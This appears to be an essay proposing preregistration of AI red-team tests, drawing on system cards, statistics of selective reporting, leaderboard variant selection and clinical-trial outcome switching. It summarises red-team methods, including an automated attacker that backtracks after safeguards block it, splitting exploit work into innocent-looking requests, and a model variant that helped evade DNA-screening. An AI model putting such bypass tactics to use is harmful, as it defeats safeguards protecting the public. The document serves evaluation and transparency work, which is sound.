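# Preregistering Red-Team Tests of AI Models to Limit Selective Reporting

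## Red teaming, system cards and preregistration

Red teaming means attacking or provoking an AI system to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Companies that build large AI models red-team them before release and report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Preregistration comes mainly from medicine. Researchers who preregister a study record a time-stamped plan in a place they do not control before they know the results.

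Preregistration would require a developer to file its red-team plans before testing, so that anyone could later compare the system card with those plans. The aim is to limit selective reporting, which is publishing some tests, measures or runs and omitting others because of their results.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners kept red for the Soviet side during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems. Majumdar and colleagues note that the AI field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, so one developer might use the term for a few experts typing questions for a week and another for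 a program that sends thousands of prompts overnight.

### One test from start to finish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a biological and chemical weapons test on Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the test in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

It begins by naming a harm Anthropic worried about: a well-funded team using the model to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Such a team would normally need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace that specialist. Anthropic calls this level of ability "CB-2".

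Red teamers then attack the model. Anthropic brought in experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity, who tried to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Most used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, because a model that keeps refusing looks less capable than it is. The experts also had web search and research tools.

The experts graded the scenarios on a scale that Anthropic had set beforehand. For "uplift", the help the model gave, a 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4, which no expert gave, meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. A second scale, from 0 to 3, covered feasibility. The biology experts' median score for uplift was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as its predecessor and comparable to a knowledgeable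 expert, while a third gave it a 0, which Anthropic did mention. With so few graders and such different scores, the reported result depends heavily on which scores the developer publishes and how it summarizes them.

Anthropic then concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, using the expert scores as one of several inputs. It cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, among other failings. It released the model with the same limits on sensitive biology research that it had placed on the previous one. Finally, Anthropic described this process in the system card, which it published on September 1, 2026.

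OpenAI described much the same sequence of work two years earlier. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list the steps as choosing the testers, deciding which version of the model they get, giving them instructions and an interface, and turning their findings into evaluations. They add that each area of testing should ideally start from a question or hypothesis about who might be harmed and how. This process already provides part of a written plan, but not a date that an outsider can check. Similarly, Anthropic describes its grading scale as predefined, which is very probably true, but readers can't verify it.

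### Four kinds of test

The biology panel is an example of expert red teaming, in which people with specialist knowledge probe the model and judge its responses. Developers also use other kinds of test, some of which are much easier to write down in advance than others.

The easiest kind of test to preregister is a fixed benchmark, which has a set list of questions and a set way of marking the answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on one such benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam that includes images. Human experts average 0.221, and Anthropic considers any score at or above that notable. Even a fixed benchmark leaves some choices open, such as which version of the test software to use. Anthropic had recently updated the software, and the update reversed the order of two older models. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new version, compared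 with 0.56 and 0.59 on the old one. Anthropic reported both sets of scores and considers the gaps too small to matter, which seems fair.

In automated red teaming, a program attacks the model being tested. Anthropic's version uses an AI model without safeguards, instructed to act like a human red teamer, to attack Claude Fable 5.1. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model; Fable is the public release, with stricter safeguards.) The attacker gets a concrete goal in a sealed-off computer environment, such as encrypting a victim's files and locking away the key, and can call the target model up to 400 times. When the safeguards block a request, the attacker is notified and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A script then checks whether the attacker reached the goal. Anthropic ran this test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as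 robust as Fable 5.

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with a static set of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and tests that unfold over several turns of conversation. OpenAI also re-ran the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones.

Outside evaluation is defined by who does the testing, and the outsiders may use any of the methods above. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One surprising finding was that, with a separate layer of biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests to help evade the screening meant to stop people from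 ordering dangerous DNA. OpenAI changed the model, and the updated variant refused every such request. SecureBio received new candidate versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

The test took under three weeks, and the model changed partway through, which does not normally happen to a drug during a clinical trial. Any registration scheme for AI would have to accommodate both short schedules and changes to the model during testing.

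### Who decides what goes in the card

The developer writes the system card and publishes it when the model comes out. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal use of the model, dangerous capabilities (in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement), and the safeguards against them.

The developer also normally chooses what a system card contains. Ahmad and colleagues leave disclosure to the developer's discretion. It might publish which versions it tested and when, the testers' backgrounds, or selected examples that influenced a decision. Regulation in California and the European Union limits this discretion somewhat but leaves much of it in place. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card in-house. It decided for each test whether to examine the model with or without safeguards, and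 it reports its choice each time. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It also plans to drop a DNA-screening test from future cards because it doubts that the scores are a good measure of real danger.

These choices are mostly sensible, and Anthropic gives its reasons for them. But readers see only the choices a developer decides to mention. If a team runs a test and leaves it out of the system card, whatever the reason, readers can't tell from the card that the test was run.

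### What preregistration does in medicine

Clinical trials had the same problem, and medicine responded with public registries. The sponsor of a trial, usually a drug company or a university, enters its plan in a database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. The entry lists the disease, the treatment, who may take part and how many patients the sponsor plans to recruit. Most importantly, it states the primary outcome, which is the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, and when doctors will make that measurement. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. The registry dates each entry and keeps the old versions, so later changes stay visible.

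Suppose a company tests a painkiller and measures pain after two, six and twelve weeks. Patients on the drug do better at six weeks but no better at the other two. Without a registry, the company can write its paper about week six, and readers won't know about the other results. If the company registered week twelve as the main outcome before the trial, it can still write that paper, but any reader who checks the registry can see that the drug failed on that outcome.

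Preregistration works best for a confirmatory test, meaning a test of a claim that somebody stated before seeing the data. The second half of SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra fits this description. OpenAI had supplied a new variant meant to fix the missing refusals, so there was a definite claim to test (that this variant refuses), and a handful of compliant answers would have refuted it.

Exploratory testing is open-ended testing meant to discover failures that nobody has specified. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could talk. Red teamers found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies without being asked to. It is hard to see how anyone could have registered a prediction about that. Much red teaming is exploratory, and giving it up for neater records would be a mistake.

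### The proposal

Under the proposal, a developer files a plan with a registry before testing a model. The registry is the body or database that holds these plans, their amendments and their results. For each test, the plan states the harm in question, the model version, the attack method, the success criterion (the result that will count as passing or failing) and the stopping rule (the condition under which testing ends). If the plan has to change, the developer files a dated amendment explaining why. In the system card, the developer must report the result of every registered test or explain why there isn't one. Exploratory testing continues as before, and the developer labels its findings as exploratory in the card.

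One of the outside tests of Fable 5.1 shows why a registration should include a success criterion and a stopping rule. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of the model and reported 11 candidate breaks. By Anthropic's account, one of these was the finding and patching of a flaw, which its policy permits, and in the other ten the testers had split the job into innocent-looking requests that the policy also permits. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's position that these are not failures, because Fable 5.1 alone never produced a working exploit, is defensible, but so is counting all four, because real attackers are free to use two models. A registered success criterion would have settled how to count them before anyone knew the results.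 A registered stopping rule would likewise show whether 74 hours was the plan from the start or someone decided during the test to stop there.

People sometimes run this proposal together with other reforms that would be worth having for their own sake.

One response to selective reporting is to publish more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) advises on designing, running and reporting tests, on the grounds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports. A longer, franker system card helps readers answer both questions, but it doesn't help with tests the card leaves out, and even a 400-page card can be selective.

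Developers can also bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026 the leading AI companies committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has started to do so with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI's pilot programme looks much more restrictive than the access its chief executive had offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, comes closest to preregistration. It proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly. Because the claims must exist before they can be tested, some of the plan is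 fixed in advance. But independence and registration address different problems. An outside evaluator has less reason to flatter the model, but can still run six tests and report only the four that gave a clear answer. A developer could also register every test without giving outsiders any access.

Company safety policies also set risk thresholds. The CB-2 level comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary. A threshold sets how dangerous a model has to be before the company must act, but it can leave open which tests will decide this and what score would be too high. The company can also revise it, and Anthropic introduced new versions of its policy in April, May and July of 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards at length, agreed with Anthropic that the next model in the series fell short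 of CB-2, but complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have triggered it. A registered success criterion would put that number on file before testing began. Anthropic might reply that there is no such number, because the judgement rests on all the evidence. It would then have to say so in the plan, and readers would know in advance that the result would be a judgement call.

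## How safety results come to be reported selectively

A developer's staff make dozens of decisions about a red-team result before it appears in a system card, many of them after seeing how the model behaved. Any of these decisions can make the published result more reassuring, and readers have no way to detect most of them.

### Where the choices are

The developer first chooses which harms to test. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps with bioweapons, hacking and fraud, gets an embarrassing result on fraud, and reports only the other two. Readers will notice the omission only if the company had promised to test for fraud, usually in its safety policy. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so a system card that omitted them would draw criticism.

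Developers also produce many versions of a model before they release one. Safety behaviour can differ a lot between versions, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could test five versions and report only the best result, or keep quoting a good result from a version it later changed. A card may name the version behind each result, but that doesn't reveal which other versions were tested but never reported.

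The same model may refuse nearly every red-team request with its safeguards on and very few with them off. Both settings are worth testing because the first shows what the public could get out of the product and the second shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed. A developer that tests both but publishes only the more favorable result is reporting selectively. Anthropic states the setting for each test, so readers at least know which one a result applies to.

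*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices open to researchers who run behavioural experiments on AI models, and notes that small changes to a prompt can produce large changes in the output. Researchers also tend to rewrite prompts as they see the responses, which makes it hard to separate preparing a test from running it. In a safety test, weak prompts make the model look safer than it is. Developers have a good reason not to publish their full set of prompts, since a list of working attacks would help attackers, and the drafts they discarded also go unreported.

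The reported success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time, and a developer can publish either figure for the same model. An attack success rate therefore means very little without details about the number of attempts. Anthropic disclosed both the call limit of its automated attacker and the number of runs per model.

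A grader also has to decide which responses were harmful. It may be a panel of experts, a script, or another AI model with written instructions. A stricter grader finds more harm in the same transcripts. If an AI grader flags responses that look harmless to the staff, they will reasonably rewrite its instructions. But they are more likely to look for such mistakes when the score is bad. The card may describe the final grader, but readers won't see the earlier versions.

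Excluding data can change a safety result. Staff drop runs that crash or time out, but it is less clear how to count refusals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions on a dangerous subject, refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the developer leaves them out. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the lower score looks safer. Readers can calculate both scores only if the developer reports the raw counts.

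The threshold is the score at which the developer starts to worry. If the developer publishes it in a dated document, anyone can check whether it has since changed. If the developer first mentions it next to the result, or never gives one (Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2), readers can't tell whether the developer chose the threshold before seeing the score.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. It can leave out a whole test, report the average when the worst case was alarming, or compute five measures and report only the most favorable. Selective reporting is easiest to do and hardest to police at this stage because a missing test leaves no trace in the card.

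### Honest people, selective results

Teams sometimes deliberately hide bad test results, though this may well be rare. Ordinary choices made after seeing the results are probably a much more common problem.

Suppose a test of 300 prompts turns up two harmful responses, and the staff reread both. One contains only facts from a school textbook, so they relabel it as harmless. The other came from a prompt with a formatting error, so they throw it out. Both decisions are correct, and the staff report no harmful responses to 299 prompts. But because they reread only the responses marked harmful, they could find only mistakes that made the model seem worse than it was. Some of the 298 responses that the grader had passed may also have been harmful.

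Anthropic reviewed the 11 candidate breaks from Trajectory Labs in a similar way and concluded that none was a real failure. To its credit, it did this publicly and gave its reasons. A developer that did the same review before writing its card could have reported no breaks.

Vaccaro calls this problem the "garden of forking paths", a term the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used for it in 2013. A researcher may run only one analysis, with no intention of fishing for a result, and still have chosen it because of how the data looked. Different data would have led to a different choice that seemed just as reasonable. This deserves much less blame than hiding a failed test, but it misleads readers just as much.

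### Ten tries at a clean result

The effect of selection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of the prompts in some category, and a tester runs a battery of 300 independent prompts. The chance that all 300 responses are harmless is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. An average battery would produce three harmful responses. A reader who sees a clean one will reasonably think that the true rate is probably below 1%.

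Now suppose the developer runs ten independent batteries. The chance that at least one of them comes out clean is

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or about 40%. If the developer publishes only the cleanest battery, then four times in ten the card will report no harmful responses to 300 prompts. That statement would be true, but the full record would show about 30 harmful responses to 3,000 prompts. Selection helps the developer even when no battery is perfectly clean. About 89% of the time, the best of the ten contains at most one harmful response, which suggests a rate of a third of a percent or less.

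A safety team probably wouldn't deliberately repeat a test until the model passed, but it could easily do so unintentionally while fixing the model. The team runs a battery of tests, finds three harmful responses, adjusts the model and runs a fresh battery. Even if the adjustments do nothing, each round has a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses, and the team will naturally stop at the first clean battery and report it as the final result. The team is more likely than not to get a clean battery within 14 rounds.

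Developers often write many prompts from the same few templates, so real prompts are not fully independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that this clustering makes a battery with no failures more likely than the formula suggests. But ten batteries built from the same templates also tend to pass or fail together, so the developer gains less by choosing the best one.

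### One experiment, 2,430 ways

Results can differ between runs because of the experiment's design as well as chance. Vaccaro showed how much design can matter, using a simulation about anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Psychologists have replicated anchoring many times in humans, and Vaccaro asked whether AI models do it too.

She used nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, each with one of three system prompts (standing instructions to the model): a human-like persona, an incentive, or nothing. She varied how far the anchor was from a sensible answer (three levels), how she presented it (three ways) and which of five questions she asked, then analysed the responses with and without outliers. These options give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, each of which a researcher could defend.

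Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore pick a version and report that AI models anchor like humans, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. A researcher could even discard the combinations that disagreed and report human-like anchoring in three models from different families, which would look like a careful check.

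Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor. Some of the spread must come from real differences between the nine models. A developer writing a system card is mostly limited to one model, but that would still leave 270 versions. Vaccaro didn't test safety behaviour, so her results don't show how large the spread would be in red teaming.

Experiments on AI agents are more open to selective reporting than psychology studies or conventional AI benchmarks because they are both cheap and flexible. A psychologist has to recruit and pay participants and get ethical approval, so running a hundred versions of a study is impractical. Conventional benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave researchers fewer choices. Testing one more configuration of an agent experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher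 can try dozens without planning to and publish only the last.

The economist John Horton and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. They argued that it is hard to see what preregistration would achieve when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration can limit this kind of searching now that high costs no longer do. She seems to be right, at least about system cards. Outsiders can easily check a cheap experiment only if they can rerun it, and most can't get an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

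The argument applies well to benchmarks and automated red teaming but poorly to expert panels, because developers won't convene ten panels of virologists in order to publish the most reassuring result. With panels, a developer can be selective mainly in how it grades and summarizes the experts' findings.

### What published documents leave out

None of this proves that developers actually select their results. The direct evidence is mostly about missing information, and there is plenty of that.

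Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025, looking for the numbers a reader needs to interpret a harm rate. Only one result in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how similar responses to related prompts were, which matters because 300 near-identical prompts provide much less information than 300 different ones. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it provides little evidence about the much longer documents published in 2026.

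Kaur's best example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which shows that a report can give exact counts and still be incomplete. Anthropic ran 328 prompts and reported that for four of them, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. A user receives a response, so the rate per response is more relevant, and Kaur points out that readers cannot calculate it from the card.

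If one bad response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, then there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. On that reading, the missing number would have made Claude 2 look no worse than the published one did, and possibly much better. A gap in a model card is therefore not in itself a sign that the developer is hiding something.

A larger survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), scored the documentation of 50 models and also found gaps. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety, partly because the scoring gave safety topics the most weight.

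*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) covers the narrower subject of whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. The researchers checked the latest system cards and published research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI against five indicators. They found that OpenAI, in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, was the first developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much this reasoning helps a monitor.

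The biggest gap is in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Nine models had a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

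The average company in the count released about 95 models, so many of them were probably minor variants that few people would expect to have their own safety report. The companies may also have run tests privately. A company that publishes nothing about any model isn't choosing its results by how they came out, and preregistration would do little about that unless someone also required the company to report.

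### A documented case of picking the best

The clearest evidence that developers choose among results after seeing them comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Developers care a great deal about the ranking these votes produce.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants on the site without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 private variants there in a single month, shortly before it released Llama 4. If a company tests 27 variants and publishes the top score, that score will be partly luck, for the same reason that the cleanest result from ten test batteries is.

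The programmer Simon Willison also noted that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its ranking got a different model.

Several of the researchers had a stake in the findings because they worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta. Cohere had entered its own models and suspected the site was showing one of them less often than rival models. It complained to the organisers in November 2024 and learned about the private testing in the discussions that followed.

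In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of the criticism. It denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said this policy had been public since March 2024 and that Cohere itself had tested nine models in early 2025. LMArena also disputed the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points to a score, arguing that it came from a simulation and depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

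LMArena may well be right about the size of the effect. But it did not deny that developers use private tests to find their best variant, and it called this "a good thing". It also confirmed that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. So both sides agree that selection happens but disagree about how much it matters. LMArena promised to label some scores "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted it to go further and ban developers from withdrawing any score.

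The comparison with safety testing is imperfect, because the Arena measures what visitors like and developers want a high ranking for different reasons than they want a clean red-team result. Releasing the safest of 27 variants would be a good idea, as long as the developer then tested it again on new prompts. But votes keep arriving on the Arena after a model's release and gradually correct a lucky score, while the score in a system card stays the same unless someone repeats the test.

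### Tests and thresholds that change

Developers have to replace a test once every new model passes it easily, because it no longer separates dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The recent Claude models all score far above human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so developers now learn little from seeing a new model beat the experts.

Anthropic announced that it planned to drop the DNA-screening test, and explained why, before the next model's results were out. A registered plan should be amended the same way. Without that notice, readers would have had to guess whether the test had stopped working or had produced an unwelcome score.

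In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how often developers change their safety policies without telling readers. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies, traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, and compared the changes with each developer's own account of them. Developers left 64% of the important changes unannounced by a strict standard, which requires the account to identify what changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% by a lenient standard that accepts a vague mention.

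Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, developers failed to announce 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. Carelessness alone would not obviously explain this difference. Zhu considers another explanation from the sociology of organisations, that institutions maintain a respectable public image while their practice drifts away from it. That would make unfavourable changes harder to see even if nobody set out to deceive.

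Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for several revisions of its main safety policy, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. Developers replaced nine files with altered text but kept the same web address or version label, so two people could have different documents with the same name.

Zhu relied heavily on AI to code the commitments, and no second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages may be off. The commitments cover security and company governance as well as tests and thresholds. Most importantly, Zhu compared only documents, so a developer that raised a threshold because its new model was about to cross it would look the same in the data as one that raised it because it had learned something about the risk.

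### What outsiders can't see

If a system card contains no fraud test, readers can't tell from the card whether the developer never ran one, cut a dull result for length, decided that the test was broken, or hid a bad score.

The surveys by Kaur, Zhu and SemiAnalysis, like the other two surveys, relied on public material. None of them showed that a developer had hidden a failed safety test, but public material was unlikely to reveal one. The lack of such findings is therefore weak evidence that no failures were hidden, though it isn't grounds for assuming that some were. Nobody outside the companies knows how many red-team tests they run without publishing the results, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the published results are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends repeating its audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent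 verification body.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because Meta had tested them on someone else's website. Their data included 5,800 contests scraped from the site, with the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. Developers run most of their red-team tests on their own computers, where outsiders can't collect such data.

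## Outcome switching in registered clinical trials

Medicine has run registries like the proposed ones for two decades. Because researchers' plans are on file, outsiders can count how often published results depart from them, which nobody can yet do for red-team tests. In about a third of trials, the main outcome in the paper differs from the registered one, and researchers seldom mention the change.

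### Why medicine built registries

A dispute over an antidepressant shows the difficulty readers faced without a trial registry. Between 1994 and 1997, the drug company SmithKline Beecham (now GSK) enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression in Study 329, which compared the company's drug paroxetine (Paxil) with an older antidepressant and a placebo. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and presented Paxil as safe and effective for this age group.

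In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud. The suit accused it of misrepresenting its data on children and suppressing four unfavourable studies, according to CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant*. In 2015, a separate team reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* and found that neither drug beat the placebo on any outcome the original researchers had specified in advance. The benefits in the 2001 paper came from measures those researchers had added later. The new team also had the original case reports for about a third of the patients. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, it concluded that the original researchers had filed some signs of suicidality under milder labels such as "mood lability".

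Keller and colleagues rejected the accusation. In a reply that Psychiatric News (2015) quoted, they called the word "misreported" "pejorative and wrong", both by the standards of the time and by current ones. But a doctor who read their paper in 2001 could not easily compare it with the plan to check whether it reported the trial accurately.

US law had required companies to register some trials since 1997, as ClinicalTrials.gov notes in *History, Policies, and Laws*, but the journals had more leverage because researchers need to publish. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), who edited leading medical journals, explained their rule on advance registration. It covered trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005, and required researchers to complete 20 fields. The editors exempted early trials that mainly look for toxic effects. For trials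 that explore the biology of a disease, each editor would decide case by case, because a strict rule might slow innovation.

The editors were already complaining about the quality of the entries. Some companies had typed "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name.

Congress followed with a statute known as FDAAA 801 on September 27, 2007. The Food and Drug Law Institute (2009) explains that the law extended registration to more kinds of trial, required sponsors to report results as well as plans, and set strict penalties for those that didn't comply.

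### Five kinds of switching

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the registered ones without saying so. Suppose the company in the earlier painkiller example, which registered pain at twelve weeks as its primary outcome, also registered quality of sleep as a secondary outcome, meaning one of lesser importance. It could switch outcomes in five ways:

- **Omission:** it leaves pain at twelve weeks out of the paper.
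- **Addition:** it presents a measure that it never registered, such as days off work, as a primary outcome.
- **Promotion:** it presents sleep as the primary outcome.
- **Demotion:** it reports pain at twelve weeks, but only among the secondary outcomes.
- **Changed timing:** it reports pain at six weeks instead.

Researchers can switch outcomes in several ways at once. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review, describes a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications at the time of the procedure, with tremor scores over about a year as a secondary outcome. In the paper, the primary outcome was the improvement in hand tremor after three months. The researchers had removed a safety measure as the primary outcome, promoted a measure of benefit in its place and changed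 when that benefit was measured.

An outcome's definition can also change while its name stays the same. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition, the odds of bleeding in one group were 0.23 times those in the other, a large and statistically significant difference. Under another, they were 0.94 times, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. "Harmful response" in a red-team test is at least as open to different definitions as "bleeding".

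Outcome switching misleads readers for the same reason that publishing only the cleanest of ten test batteries does. If a drug does nothing, a single outcome has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit at the usual threshold. With twelve independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will do so is about 26%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, so the true figure is lower.

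### How often it happens

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that each compared published trials with their registry entries. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies fell between 17% and 45%. Among studies that used only outcomes registered before the trial began, the median was 41%.

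The 2023 review reached a similar estimate from a much larger sample. It pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. The rates were not noticeably lower in more recent articles.

These figures count every discrepancy, including innocent ones. Jones and colleagues found eight studies that had checked whether the changes helped the researchers get a statistically significant result. In the median study, half of the changes did, but the effect of many could not be determined. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 changes that could be assessed favoured a significant result. They also cite a 2024 study of stroke trials, which found that researchers with negative results tended to omit or demote outcomes, while those with positive results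 tended to add or promote them, a pattern that honest corrections would not obviously follow.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, tried to measure how much the changes matter. They randomly sampled trials published between 2011 and 2015 and found 389 with a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. In 130 of these (33%), the researchers running the trial had changed at least one primary outcome.

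Chen and colleagues then converted the results to odds ratios, where 1 means the treatment made no difference and lower numbers mean a larger benefit. Odds ratios in the trials with changes were on average 0.84 times those in the other trials, so the reported effects were about 16% larger. This is suggestive but not very robust. When they left out trials that compared more than two groups of patients, the ratio rose to 0.96, which is consistent with no difference. Trials that changed their outcomes also differed in other ways, such as being less likely to have purely commercial funding. Adjusting for such differences left the result about the same, but adjustment can't show that switching caused the larger effects.

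The mix of changes varies considerably between studies. The table compares results from Jones and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), which covers trials in gastroenterology and liver journals. Each figure is a share of that study's discrepancies. The first column is approximate because some of the studies Jones and colleagues reviewed did not count every kind of discrepancy.

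| Kind of change | Jones and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| Addition | 31% | 31% | 5% |
| Promotion | 11% | 1% | 17% |
| Demotion | 17% | 5% | 8% |
| Changed timing | 19% | 13% | 42% |

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in how people classify changes. If a paper replaces one outcome with another, people could reasonably call that an omission, an addition or both.

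Drug trials during the COVID-19 pandemic were run under time pressure, which makes their conditions closer to those of AI testing. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, examined 251 reports of these trials. For 212 of the reports, they could compare the primary outcomes with a registry entry, and they found switching in 104, or 49%. Only 16 of the 104 disclosed the change. They also compared 78 early drafts with the versions later published in journals, and found that peer review brought no major improvement on most of the things they checked.

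More recent studies cover single specialties. In the gastroenterology study, 76 of 285 trials (27%) had a major discrepancy. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 papers (27%) did not match the registered ones at all, and those in another 98 matched only in part. Only four papers gave specific reasons for the differences. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) used a very small sample of trials on recovery from knee replacement. Researchers had registered only 13 of the 94 trials in advance, and only four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registration.

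*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), researchers had changed a primary outcome in a way that could affect how people interpret the trial. In about 90% of the trials with any substantive change, researchers disclosed it in neither the registry nor the paper. They made nearly all the changes after the main data collection had ended. But the most common kind of change was a clearer or more specific definition, and some researchers were probably just tidying up an entry they had neglected.

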